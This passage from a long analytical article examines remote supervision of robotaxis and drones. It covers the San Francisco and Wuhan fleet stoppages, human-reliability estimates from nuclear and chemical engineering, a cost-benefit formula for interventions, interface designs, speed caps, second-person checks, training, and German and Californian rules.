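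Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out. According to Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, a Waymo director told the hearing that cars in that area no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals. This should shorten the queue far more than hiring a few agents would, but it removes a human check when the streets are unusually chaotic. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show that the check was unnecessary, because they may include crossings that an agent confirmed.

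### Other fleets that stopped in 2026

The closest comparison since then comes from Wuhan in central China, where robotaxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the road on 31 March 2026. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). At least 100 cars were affected, and nobody was injured. A traffic officer quoted by GDN Online said the doors opened but some passengers hesitated to get out into heavy traffic.

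The police blamed a "system failure". According to TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026), some analysts suggested that a fault in the cars' cloud connection or algorithms had triggered a safety stop. Baidu had not commented on the cause by late April, when The Star published *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026).

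If the connection failed in Wuhan, Apollo Go's staff might have been unable to reach the cars at all, unlike Waymo's agents in San Francisco, who could reach their cars but had too many requests. Extra agents would then have made no difference in Wuhan. The published accounts of the Wuhan stoppage don't describe what the remote staff could see or do that evening, so they are evidence that the whole fleet stopped but not that supervisors were overloaded.

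San Francisco had further trouble after the fireworks on 4 July, when driverless cars "became immobilized in travel lanes" and trapped shuttle buses, according to a letter from the mayor quoted by KQED. Gazetteer SF's *Take me Waymo, I'm home* reports that Waymo cited unplanned road closures, and that a number of its cars ran out of battery power and had to be towed. Remote agents can help a car deal with a closed road, but they can't recharge it if its battery runs out while it waits for them.

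Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November after several of its cars could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Neither this report nor the accounts of 4 July establish that remote assistance was overloaded. A remedy designed for dark traffic lights has limited use in a flood, however, because permission to cross a junction doesn't help a car that can't drive through the water beyond it.

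### Whether a queue leads to worse decisions

An agent who can see hundreds of cars waiting has a reason to hurry. Waymo assesses its agents partly on handling time, which could add to the pressure. Hurried agents would probably look at each scene more briefly and make more mistakes, but no published study appears to have tested this with remote assistants.

The best evidence about real queues comes from hospitals. *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety* (Diwas KC and Christian Terwiesch, 2009) found that porters moved patients faster when demand was high, and that heart and chest surgery patients went home sooner. But long periods of overwork were associated with slower work and with more deaths among the surgery patients. People do speed up when others are waiting, and their work can suffer. However, deciding to discharge a patient takes much longer than making a decision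 about a junction, so the size of these effects can't be applied to remote supervisors.

Experiments closer to remote supervision, such as the one by Veitch and colleagues with simulated ships, varied time or workload rather than the length of a queue. Participants did worse under pressure, but they faced a fixed deadline. An agent with a queue can still spend a full minute on each car, though the cars behind it then wait longer.

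The San Francisco records show that agents answered slowly, but contain no evidence that they gave wrong answers. The agents may have worked at their usual pace and let the queue grow, or they may have hurried and still fallen behind.

Hurrying may sometimes be reasonable. In the queue example, cutting each answer from 60 to 30 seconds clears the backlog 20 minutes sooner. If it also raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, agents would give 40 wrong answers instead of 20 across the 1,000 requests. The extra errors might be acceptable if they only make a car wait longer, but not if they send the car into a junction in front of a fire engine.

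Waymo could measure the trade-off from its own records by comparing the answers its agents gave after 5 p.m. on 20 December with their answers to similar questions on a quiet Saturday.

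## How much protection a human intervention can be credited with

A company that relies on remote supervisors to prevent injuries needs to estimate how often they will fail. Safety engineers have made such estimates for people in nuclear control rooms since at least the 1970s, and chemical companies use a simpler convention. The methods of calculation apply fairly well to remote supervision, but the failure rates apply poorly because emergencies in these plants usually leave people minutes or hours to respond, and a remote supervisor may have less time.

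### Multiplying the layers

Engineers start with how often a hazard arises, then multiply by the chance that each safety layer fails to stop it:

harm frequency = hazard frequency × *P*₁ × *P*₂ × … × *P*ₙ

Suppose a fleet meets 10,000 situations a year in which someone would be hurt if neither the software nor the remote supervisor intervened. The software fails in one in 1,000 of them, and the supervisor fails to prevent the injury in one in ten of those. The fleet then injures 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1 person a year. Without the supervisor it would injure ten, so an engineer would credit the supervisor with a tenfold reduction in risk.

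This multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent, meaning that the supervisor is no more likely to fail when the software has already failed. Otherwise, *P*₂ has to be the supervisor's chance of failing in the cases where the software failed. A good record on ordinary alerts doesn't measure that chance, because in most of those alerts the software had recognised its problem and stopped safely.

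### Layers that fail together

A shared camera is the plainest way to lose independence. Suppose that low sun or dirt on a lens causes 30% of the software's failures, and that a supervisor looking at the same picture fails in 95% of those cases. In the other 70%, the supervisor still fails one time in ten. The overall chance of failure is

0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.355

and the fleet injures between three and four people a year instead of one. Better training would barely help. If supervisors cut their failures with a clear picture from one in ten to one in 100, the overall figure would fall only to 0.292.

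The alert, the video and the supervisor's reply all travel over the network, so one fault can cut off all three, possibly for every vehicle in a city. In The Driverless Digest's *Inside Waymo's Remote Assistance Program with Dr. Missy Cummings* (2026), Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the maximum latency is what matters and that the median is misleading. May Mobility's worst one-way latency is several times its average. If slow periods tend to coincide with emergencies, as they might in a power cut, a yearly average would overstate the protection that remote supervisors provide.

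The software's misreading of a scene can also mislead the supervisor. If an alert describes a collision as a minor bump from the side, a hurried supervisor may look for a dented door and not for a person under the car. If the software doesn't recognise a hazard at all, it may never send an alert, and an assistant who works from a queue of alerts would then miss the hazard every time, however skilled they were.

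Software meant to catch a supervisor's error can also miss it. In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman imagines a trolley whose software asks a remote worker whether a traffic light is green or red. The developers have trained it to use the reply, so an answer of "green" all but guarantees that the trolley will enter the junction. The software still controls the motors, but it no longer independently checks the colour of the light. The Waymo car that passed a school bus in Austin after an agent's wrong answer may have had the same weakness.

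Nuclear engineers have a rough correction for such dependence. It comes from Sandia National Labs' 1983 *Handbook of human-reliability analysis*, by Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann. If a person would fail at a task with probability *N* on its own, the correction raises that probability to (1 + *N*) / 2 when the task depends heavily on an earlier one that has failed. A supervisor who normally fails one time in ten would then fail 55% of the time, and one who normally fails one time in 100 would fail 50.5% of the time. Swain and Guttmann meant the formula for linked human tasks, such as one operator checking another's work, so applying it to a person and a computer is only an analogy. Still, it shows that a supervisor's usual reliability may matter little when dependence is strong.

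### Error probabilities from nuclear control rooms

The handbook sets out a method called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. An analyst breaks a job into small steps and gives each one a human error probability. For diagnosing a fault, the probability depends on the time available. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, cite these values:

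| Time available to diagnose the event | Estimated chance of failure |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 |

The values come from the handbook's screening table, which analysts use for a deliberately cautious first estimate. A second table gives lower failure probabilities at 20 and 30 minutes, but it also lists failure within the first minute as certain.

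Read literally, the table is too strict for simple visual judgements, because it gives a remote supervisor no credit for any emergency that is over within a minute. That covers nearly every hazard facing a moving car. Mutzenich's participants took about six seconds to decide what a stationary car should do, and 92% of their answers were correct. A reactor crew has a harder job because it must infer a hidden fault from several alarms that may sound close together. The table suits a shore operator dealing with a fire on a ferry better than it suits a remote driver.

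Boring and Blackman's main subject is SPAR-H, a simpler method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the US nuclear regulator. It starts with a failure probability of 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action, such as operating the correct switch. The analyst then multiplies by factors for eight influences on performance. These are some of the multipliers for diagnosis:

| Influence | Condition | Multiplier |
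|---|---|---|
| Time | Inadequate | None; failure is certain |
| Time | Barely adequate | 10 |
| Time | Extra | 0.1 |
| Stress | High | 2 |
| Stress | Extreme | 5 |
| Complexity | High | 5 |
| Experience and training | Low | 10 |
| Display and controls | Poor | 10 |
| Display and controls | Missing or misleading | 50 |

A supervisor with barely enough time and high stress would fail with a probability of 0.01 × 10 × 2 = 0.2. Under extreme stress, the probability is 0.5. If the scene is also highly complex, multiplication gives 2.5, which is impossible for a probability. SPAR-H therefore applies a correction when three or more influences are unfavourable, which reduces the result to 0.72.

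By this method, the same supervisor would fail one time in 1,000 with extra time and no unusual stress, as when deciding what to do about a parked van, but could fail in half of the emergencies that leave barely enough time.

SPAR-H starts from the assumption that wrong actions are a tenth as common as wrong diagnoses. That may be right for operating a labelled switch, but it looks doubtful for remote driving. When Vay's least experienced trainees braked too late for signs and lights, they had nearly always noticed them but then pressed the pedal too weakly. Novice remote drivers may therefore make more errors in action than in diagnosis.

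### Where these numbers came from

The tables make the handbook's error probabilities look more precise than they are. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, reviewed the main methods and concluded that only a few of these probabilities have some basis in empirical evidence, and that the handbook's authors probably had to adapt even those to nuclear plants. The rest are expert judgement, based on the authors' decades of experience in industrial and military facilities rather than on counts of actual errors.

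SPAR-H inherited many of its values from the handbook. Boring and Blackman report that where the handbook had no suitable number, the developers used other methods or extrapolated by judgement. In the 1995 version, they gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10 because they considered it comparable to poor training. The multipliers for good conditions have no direct link to data. Boring and Blackman also accept that the influences may overlap and that their effects may not multiply. A rushed supervisor is usually also stressed, so an analyst who applies both multipliers could count the same difficulty twice.

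The figures for extreme stress matter most for a sudden emergency, but they are among the least well supported. The handbook puts the chance of a failed diagnosis under extreme stress at 0.25, while SPAR-H, which drew on the handbook, puts it at 0.05. Researchers have few data to settle the difference because terrifying people in an experiment is difficult and raises ethical problems.

Some methods also leave out the possibility that people will misunderstand a situation even when they have plenty of time. The NRC describes one, based on timing crews in simulators, that estimates only the chance of not responding in time. In effect, it assumes that a crew with enough time will diagnose the problem correctly. The agent in Austin was looking at a stationary, empty car and still gave the wrong answer, and the pilot of the Nogales drone kept trying to fix the wrong fault.

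The NRC has since built a newer method on broader data, including records from nuclear plants and other industries, simulator results and laboratory experiments, though the data still include expert judgement. Forty years after the handbook, the NRC also paid the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to examine the technical basis for how the newer method adjusts error probabilities for influences such as stress.

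Researchers have barely begun to estimate error probabilities for remote supervisors of driverless cars. In *Human-Autonomy Teams*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2025) adapt the nuclear engineers' list of influences and add ones specific to the job, such as latency, the number of vehicles per operator and what passengers are doing. They also apply the list to the software, treating a vehicle's limited computing power, for example, as the counterpart of a person's limited attention. They identify which influences an analyst should consider but don't attach error probabilities to them. They also doubt that safety-critical help can always be clearly separated from other help in real traffic, or that there will always be enough time to tell which kind a situation needs.

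Operators could estimate how often supervisors fail by staging unannounced emergencies in a simulator. If supervisors succeeded in 29 independent trials in a row, the operator could be 95% confident that they fail less than one time in ten under those conditions. Showing a failure rate below one in 100 with the same confidence would take 299 straight successes. Supervisors may behave differently when they know a person could die, so the results would be stronger evidence of how well they recognise and understand a scene than of anything that depends on fear.

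### The chemical industry's one in ten

Chemical companies commonly avoid these calculations by using layer of protection analysis, which rounds each layer's chance of failure to a power of ten. By convention, an operator's response to an alarm is usually given a 0.1 chance of failure. A plant that wants more than a tenfold reduction in risk generally has to add equipment, such as a valve that closes automatically.

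Even the tenfold credit applies only under certain conditions. The alarm must not depend on the equipment whose failure caused the problem. The operator needs a clear, practised action to take and enough time to complete it, often ten minutes or more. If the plant can't meet these conditions, engineers give the operator's response no credit. The 0.1 failure probability behind the tenfold credit is a conservative round number that engineers find workable, not a measured error rate.

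A supervisor's intervention might be credited as protection when a robotaxi has stopped after a collision, if the car stays still until the supervisor has looked underneath and all around it, and if the supervisor's instruction is simply to keep it there and call an ambulance. Approving the software's proposal would be hard to credit, because the alert, the evidence and the proposal all come from the system that may be wrong. When a moving car is three seconds from a pedestrian, intervention cannot be credited because the supervisor has too little time to act.

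A tenfold reduction in injuries is a reasonable upper limit to assume for remote supervision until operators publish evidence for more. That would still be a large benefit, preventing nine out of ten injuries in the cases it covered, but operators haven't shown how many cases those would be.

### When intervention helps on balance

Layer-of-protection calculations account for the harm that supervisors fail to prevent, but not the harm they cause. A fairer estimate has to subtract that harm from the harm they prevent.

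Let *q* be the share of alerts that are truly dangerous. In those cases, the supervisor has a chance *r* of rescuing the situation and averting a harm *L*, so the average gain per alert is *qrL*. The remaining share, 1 − *q*, would have ended safely without help. In those, the supervisor has a chance *c* of intervening in a way that causes harm, and the size of that harm is *H*. The net benefit per alert is therefore

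*B* = *qrL* − (1 − *q*)*cH*

Take some invented values. One alert in 100 is dangerous (*q* = 0.01), and the supervisor rescues 70% of those (*r* = 0.7). Measure harm in serious crashes, so that *L* = 1. In 2% of the benign alerts the supervisor does something harmful (*c* = 0.02), and on average this is half as bad as a serious crash (*H* = 0.5). Then

*B* = 0.01 × 0.7 × 1 − 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0070 − 0.0099 = −0.0029

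Over 10,000 alerts, the supervisor prevents 70 serious crashes but causes harm equivalent to 99 such crashes. The fleet would be safer without this supervisor, even though most rescue attempts succeed.

The next table changes one value at a time.

| Change | Net benefit over 10,000 alerts, in serious crashes |
|---|---|
| None | −29.0 |
| The supervisor rescues 90% of dangerous cases, not 70% | −9.0 |
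| Harmful interventions fall from 2% to 1% of benign alerts | +20.5 |
| 2% of alerts are dangerous, not 1% | +42.0 |
| A harmful intervention is a tenth as bad as a serious crash, not half | +50.2 |
| Half of the dangerous alerts leave no time for a rescue | −64.0 |

Rescuing more people in real emergencies could hardly reverse the loss on its own, since the supervisor would have to succeed 99% of the time to break even. Reducing the harm done by unnecessary interventions works much better, because benign alerts outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to one. A supervisor whose only drastic option is to keep a parked car parked has an *H* close to zero and will nearly always do more good than harm, which may not be true of the same person ordering abrupt stops on a motorway.

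Rearranging the formula shows that intervention helps when

*q* / (1 − *q*) > *cH* / (*rL*)

so the result depends on ratios, and small values for everything can still produce a net loss. As software improves, *q* may fall because fewer alerts are dangerous. Supervisors would then have to become less harmful at the same rate just to remain worthwhile.

The invented value of *c* is almost certainly too high for routine robotaxi assistance. At that rate, a company whose agents handled 10,000 alerts a week would have about 200 harmful interventions a week, while Waymo and Zoox together have filed a little over 2,700 crash reports of all kinds since 2021. But *q* is probably also far below 1%, since most alerts are about parked vans and closed lanes, so the low crash count doesn't show whether the balance is positive.

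The formula omits cases where a supervisor makes a dangerous situation worse, as the Nogales pilot did when he cut the link to his drone. *r* should also count only rescues that the vehicle would not have managed by itself. Both corrections reduce the calculated benefit. The formula also omits a benefit, the convenience of getting a stuck car moving, which is the main reason companies employ remote assistants.

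### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) set out the classic objection to using people as a backup. Designers automate a job because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave operators the tasks that the designers couldn't work out how to automate, and expect them to take over when the automation fails. Those moments are likely to be the hardest, and the operators will have had little recent practice.

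Bainbridge also doubted that anyone could supervise automation well by watching it. People struggle to pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. If a computer decides faster or better than a person can, the person has no good way to check each decision in real time.

The argument about attention applies less to Waymo's agents, who answer a queue of requests, than to people who watch the same vehicles all shift. The argument about practice applies to both, and it gets stronger as the fleet gets safer. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, which takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week. If we assume, for illustration, that its cars produce one serious emergency per million miles, then at four million miles a week each agent would handle one about every 17 months. If the software became ten times safer, with the same mileage and staff,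 that interval would grow to about 14 years.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. For robotaxi companies, that would mean paying for agents to rehearse emergencies that most of them will never face. Researchers can't yet use crash data to test this prediction, because the companies don't publish how their agents performed in the serious alerts they received.

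### The limits of rescue from a distance

Koopman accepts that driverless vehicles need human help, arguing that any useful system will meet situations its developers didn't prepare it for and that asking for help is then sensible. But people will make mistakes, especially when a company puts them in a high-risk situation under time pressure. Koopman doesn't rule out that careful operators can be safe.

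Two wrong answers by Waymo agents have become public, one at a red light in 2024 and one at the school bus in 2026. They support the prediction that such mistakes will happen, but don't show how often. The only known physical consequence is the moped rider's fall. Both cases fit Koopman's account of software that carries out a person's mistake without correcting it.

In *Missy Cummings*, an early 2025 episode of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast, Cummings described remote operation as unregulated and called for a big red button that lets a supervisor stop a machine, which is standard in robotics. She pointed to a Waymo car that kept circling a car park with a passenger inside while a remote worker said they couldn't stop it. She also blamed the lack of a button for the severity of the pedestrian's injuries in the Cruise crash.

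The car park is a good case for the button because the car circled long enough for someone to use it, but the Cruise crash is a weak one. A car moving at a steady 7 mph covers 20 feet in about two seconds, or about four if it accelerates evenly from rest to that speed. A supervisor would have had to understand the scene before the car moved off, or within a second or two afterwards, to spare the woman most of the dragging. The staff in Arizona might have managed that if the car had waited, but with only a button they would probably have pressed it too late.

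The Coventry researchers similarly argue in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote vehicle operations, that the industry should stop asking whether remote operation is technically possible and ask when it is appropriate. They would keep developing some remote roles and constrain or avoid others.

Tesla's crashes give some support for treating remote driving as one of the roles to constrain. A remote driver was in control in five of the 43 robotaxi crashes that Motorhead counted through September 2026, or about 12%. Tesla hasn't said how far its staff drive remotely, but they do it only as a last resort and at no more than 10 mph, so their share of the total distance is presumably tiny. Remote driving therefore seems to produce many more crashes per mile than the software does, though the comparison is unfair to remote drivers, who take over in tight places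 where the software could not continue. In the formula, Tesla's record suggests a high *c* and, because all five crashes happened at less than 10 mph, probably a low *H*.

### Leaving urgent hazards to the vehicle

The companies answer that critics are objecting to a job remote assistants don't do. Waymo, as quoted by Koopman, says its driving system is responsible for "all real-time driving tasks and decision-making". On this account, if a child runs into the road, the car brakes without anyone in a control room having to react.

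In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers and found about 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or worse. Remote agents can't account for much of that difference. Most serious crashes develop faster than anyone could understand them through a screen, so the vehicle must have done the braking and steering.

Cummings objected in the podcast that Waymo would need at least 250 million miles before anyone could compare it properly with human drivers. This was reasonable at the time, because fatal crashes are rare enough to justify a threshold that large, but it is now out of date. By early 2026 Waymo was driving more than four million miles a week, a rate that adds 250 million miles in a little over 14 months, so it has almost certainly passed that threshold.

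A fleet's crash rate can't show whether remote assistance makes the cars safer or more dangerous, because it reflects the cars and the remote agents together. A fleet could have an excellent record even if its agents caused a few crashes and prevented none, or partly because they kept stopped cars from moving off at the wrong moment.

If remote assistants play no part in urgent hazards, as the companies say, a safety engineer should give them no credit for preventing collisions in those situations, and the vehicle has to be safe enough without them. If a company answers regulators' questions about remote assistants' mistakes by saying that the assistants are irrelevant to real-time safety, it can't also count them as a backup when it argues that its service is safe.

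The reply also doesn't cover everything that goes wrong. The car that dragged the woman in San Francisco was handling an urgent situation by itself, as designed. The school bus incident was not urgent in the companies' sense, since the car had already stopped, but the agent's answer still determined whether the car would drive past children.

### Problems nobody anticipated

The best argument for keeping a person involved is that people can solve problems nobody wrote a rule for. In January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 just after take-off from New York. The crew's checklist for losing both engines was written for a much higher altitude. Captain Chesley Sullenberger judged that he couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the birds struck. All 155 people on board survived.

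Sullenberger was in the aircraft and had decades of flying experience. A remote pilot would have had the same few minutes but less sense of how the aircraft was responding, and an assistant taking the alert from a queue would have used some of that time to find out what had happened. Remote crews do sometimes recover from an emergency, though. The Coast Guard drone crew that accidentally cut the drone's fuel in 2004 restarted the engine from the ground.

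Robotaxi data neither confirm nor refute this argument, because a crash that an agent prevented does not appear in federal crash records. Companies could supply the missing evidence by replaying each intervention in simulation to see what the vehicle would have done without it.

A person has most to add in an unfamiliar scene, because the software may have nothing useful to offer. But the person's own practice also helps least there, and understanding the scene takes longest. If the vehicle has stopped somewhere safe, the supervisor can take several minutes, consult a colleague or phone the fire service, and has a real chance of working out what to do. There is rarely time for any of that while the vehicle is still moving.

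## Designs and rules that ask less of the supervisor

Engineers can give supervisors more time by having the vehicle stop before it sends a request for help. They can also limit what supervisors can do, so that a mistake causes less damage. Each measure has its own risk, and regulators have adopted them unevenly.

### Stopping first and asking afterwards

A vehicle that reaches a minimal risk condition before it requests help removes most of the time pressure on the supervisor. A supervisor who would have had five seconds to choose a way past a lorry can take a minute, and a slow answer only delays the passenger. The extra time helps the supervisor understand the situation and reduces stress.

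The main risk is that the vehicle stops in a bad place. In 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting in Austin that killed three people and put 14 in hospital. It blocked an ambulance until emergency workers steered it away by hand, according to *When Stopping Fails*. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as a precaution and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and could not clear the road.

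These cars were unlikely to hit anyone while stopped, but their stops caused problems for other people. The paper's 11 incidents come from news reports, hearings and public records, so they show what kinds of harm stopping can cause but not how often that harm occurs.

Moving to a better place can also hurt someone, as in the Cruise crash. Whether the vehicle should move depends on why it stopped. It should stay still after a collision until a person has checked around and underneath it, but it should usually leave the lane, if it can, after a sensor fault on a fast road. This design still depends on the vehicle recognising a crash, because software that misjudges what happened will follow the wrong rule.

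Stopping first also increases the need for staff, because each stopped car has to wait for an answer. During the San Francisco power cut, many cars were waiting at once.

### Choosing a path instead of steering

A supervisor who picks a route and leaves the steering to the vehicle can't cause the growing swings that come from steering over a delayed link. Designers still have to decide how the supervisor should describe the route.

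*Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to guide cars through simulated motorway roadworks. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed points for the car to connect, or picked one of up to three paths the software suggested. The 23 participants were 28 or younger and had never done such work. They handled one to four cars at a time and had two minutes to get them all through.

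| Method | Fewest inputs per car at the standard zoom | Workload, out of 20 | Usability, out of 100 | Deviation from the lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking a suggested path | 3 | 6.1 | 82 | Lowest |
| Placing points | 7 | 8.0 | 65 | 38% higher |
| Drawing a path | 10 | 9.7 | 58 | 35% higher |

Participants missed more requests when several cars needed help, and the increase was steepest when they had to draw. Average workload rose from 5.5 with one car to 9.5 with four.

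The experiment left out latency, and the cars avoided collisions by themselves. It also did not measure whether participants would reject a dangerous suggestion. The main risk of this design is that a supervisor choosing among the software's suggestions may accept a bad one that they would never have drawn themselves.

*Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, by Nick, Käppler and Deml, reports smaller differences. The 18 participants dealt with recorded street scenes by drawing a path, setting points, or labelling the obstacle as free to pass, static or dynamic. Labelling took 28 seconds on average, drawing 34 and setting points 36, but the differences were not statistically significant. Participants found labelling the least demanding.

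A car at 30 mph travels about 375 metres in 28 seconds, so even the quickest method suits only a vehicle that has stopped or has ample warning. The participants were beginners and got faster with practice, but they would need to be several times faster to help a moving car.

Labelling also gives the vehicle the least to check. The Waymo agent who answered "No" about the school bus was in effect labelling the scene. Labelling may therefore be the method that most needs another safeguard, even though it is the easiest for the supervisor.

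In *Guiding, not Driving*, Tener and Lanir (2025) designed a tablet interface with commands such as "bypass from left" and tried it with 14 experienced remote operators. Their proposed workstation keeps a steering wheel and pedals for harder cases, such as merging at a busy junction. Video delay is most dangerous at busy junctions, so adopting the whole design would keep one of the riskiest uses of remote driving.

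All three teams used routine problems, such as roadworks and blocked lanes. Their results are good evidence about which controls are easier to use, but weak evidence about what a frightened supervisor would do with them.

### Speed caps and onboard vetoes

Colley and colleagues cite Cummings' argument that it would be unsafe to expect a remote operator to take over a fast-moving vehicle within seconds, and that a takeover is reasonable only below about 10 mph or after the vehicle has pulled over. Tesla's cap is also 10 mph.

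Suppose a remote driver takes 0.3 seconds to react, the round-trip latency is 0.4 seconds and the car brakes firmly, at 6.5 metres per second squared. After a hazard appears, the car travels 4.7 metres before stopping if it was going 10 mph, and 23 metres if it was going 30 mph. At the lower speed, it also has a ninth of the kinetic energy if it crashes before braking.

A 10 mph cap on remote driving is better at limiting damage than at preventing collisions. Tesla's remote drivers have hit obstacles even below the cap, mostly in tight spaces that would have been difficult at any speed. A car limited to 10 mph would be a hazard on a fast road, so the cap should apply to the remote driver but not to the vehicle when it pulls over by itself.

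An onboard veto, which lets the vehicle refuse a command that its sensors indicate is dangerous, can't catch every wrong answer from the supervisor. It can also block a correct command. Suppose the software mistakes steam from a manhole for a wall. The supervisor recognizes the steam and tells the car to go, but the car refuses.

A company could let the supervisor override the veto, but a mistaken supervisor could then drive the car into a real wall. Limiting the car to walking pace during an override, and having it still brake on contact, would reduce the harm from such a mistake. Engineers could also apply the veto to stop commands. If a supervisor ordered an abrupt stop with a motorcycle close behind, the car could slow gently instead, unless it was about to hit something.

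### Displays that explain a stop

The experiment with withheld alerts suggested that supervisors make more needless interventions when a display doesn't explain a stop. The obvious remedy is for the display to state the reason, such as "passenger boarding" or "waiting for a gap".

In Tener and Lanir's design, a bar across the top of the screen shows the road situation and the rules that apply there, because the operator usually joins without knowing what led up to the request. The bar also shows whether the vehicle, a remote assistant or a remote driver is in control. Labelling this clearly might prevent some mode errors, such as moving a control without realising what it now operates.

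Eye tracking in the roadworks experiment showed that participants looked mostly at the main view and very little at the list of requests. A supervisor may therefore miss an explanation at the edge of the screen, particularly when something alarming is happening in the middle.

Tener and Lanir assume that the vehicle can usually identify why it can't continue. If it can't, a plausible but wrong explanation could discourage the supervisor from looking further. If the display could show "reason unknown", the supervisor would know to start from the camera picture, although the search would take longer.

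### A second person for irreversible actions

Some commands are hard to undo, such as moving a car after it has hit someone or cutting the link to a drone. A company could require two people to approve these commands separately, but let either one alone order the vehicle to stay where it is.

If each of two people wrongly approves a dangerous move 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will approve it in 0.64% of cases. Their errors are unlikely to be independent if they see the same pictures. Under the nuclear handbook's formula for strong dependence, the second person would repeat the first person's mistake 54% of the time, so the check would remove only about half of the errors, and both people would approve the move in 4.3% of cases.

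A 2020 review of hospital studies by Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little good evidence to conclude that nurses make fewer medication errors when they double-check each other's work. A second supervisor would be more useful if they looked at different cameras and answered before seeing their colleague's answer.

A second check makes needless delay more likely. If each person also wrongly refuses a safe move 8% of the time, at least one of them will refuse about 15% of safe moves. The delay matters little when a car is parked safely after a crash, but a great deal when it is blocking an ambulance. Requiring two people for every answer would also double the work during a surge.

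In the Nogales drone crash, checking the lever positions depended on a hurried pilot remembering to ask for help. Software could have blocked the transfer of control until someone else had confirmed the positions.

### Rehearsing rare emergencies

Simulators let supervisors practise rare emergencies, but the practice has to include surprises. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on abnormal events, presented both as the pilots knew them from training and in unexpected ways. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but their responses to the unexpected ones were slower and much less consistent.

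Varied practice seems to help. In a 2018 simulator study by Landman and colleagues, airline pilots who had trained with unpredictable, varied scenarios coped better with a surprising new problem than those who had trained with predictable ones.

The benefit fades without more practice. A 1998 meta-analysis by Winfred Arthur and colleagues found that performance fell by well over one standard deviation when a skill went unused for more than a year, and that it fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Casner's team later found the same pattern in airline pilots, whose handling of the controls held up better than their ability to keep track of the flight and recognise failures. Remote assistants do almost entirely mental work, so their skills may fade faster than those of remote drivers.

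These studies did not test remote supervisors or show how often they should practise. If each agent faces a serious emergency only every year or two, practising once at the start of the job is probably too little. Cost is a poor reason to leave emergencies out of training, because Waymo's roughly 300 agents could each rehearse for eight hours a year in a total of 2,400 hours, less than 0.5% of its centres' staffed hours.

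Training supervisors only on disasters could teach them to intervene too readily. Trainers should include alarming scenarios where the right response is to wait, and score needless interventions as well as missed ones.

### Watching before anything goes wrong

North Carolina State University's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* describes a proposal by Jing Feng and colleagues at the university, announced in March 2026, to involve supervisors earlier. Most centres wait for the vehicle to report a problem. Under the proposal, supervisors would receive more information, monitor vehicles more closely and anticipate trouble.

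This would help supervisors who have to join an unfamiliar scene after an alert. Feng also recommends choosing carefully which vehicles one person watches, because two cars close together might meet the same erratic driver at the same moment, and the supervisor could help only one.

The researchers have not yet tested the approach, and it is harder for the supervisor in some ways. Close monitoring is tiring and may encourage micro-management. Feng says research shows that people monitor two vehicles very well but do much worse with four. Waymo now has about 70 people on duty for its 3,000 cars. It would need about 1,500 if each person monitored two cars, and 600 if each monitored five.

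A company could more realistically use the idea selectively. Its software might assign someone to watch a car for the two minutes before it reaches a flooded street or a large crowd. This would help with hazards the company can predict, but many emergencies come without warning.

### What the rules require in December 2026

Regulators differ over whether to make the supervisor more competent or the vehicle less dependent on one.

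| Rule | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main demands on the person | Main demands on the machine or company |
|---|---|---|---|
| German autonomous-driving law | In force since 2021 | Approve manoeuvres, switch the system off when necessary, contact passengers | Stop safely, propose manoeuvres, refuse dangerous ones |
| German remote-driving ordinance | In force since December 2025, for five years | Drive the vehicle from a control centre | Obtain approval for the trial |
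| California's driverless-vehicle regulations | Adopted in April 2026, with some parts phased in | Hold a licence and train for each type of task | Answer emergency services quickly, report stoppages, describe latency |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Does not apply directly to cars, drones or ships | Understand the system and be able to override it | Build the system so that a person can do so |
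| US rule for routine drone flights beyond sight | Not yet final | Undecided | Undecided |

Germany comes closest to requiring the vehicle to stop before it requests help from the supervisor. The law dates from 2021 and the detailed ordinance from 2022, according to KBA, the federal motor transport authority. The law creates a "technical supervisor", who does not have to watch the vehicle continuously. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first reach a minimal risk condition, then suggest manoeuvres and send the data the supervisor needs to judge them.

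The law also requires the vehicle to check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders, and to stop safely instead of carrying it out if it would endanger someone. The vehicle must also stop safely if it loses the radio link. It must warn the supervisor early enough for them to act, but the law doesn't specify how many seconds that means.

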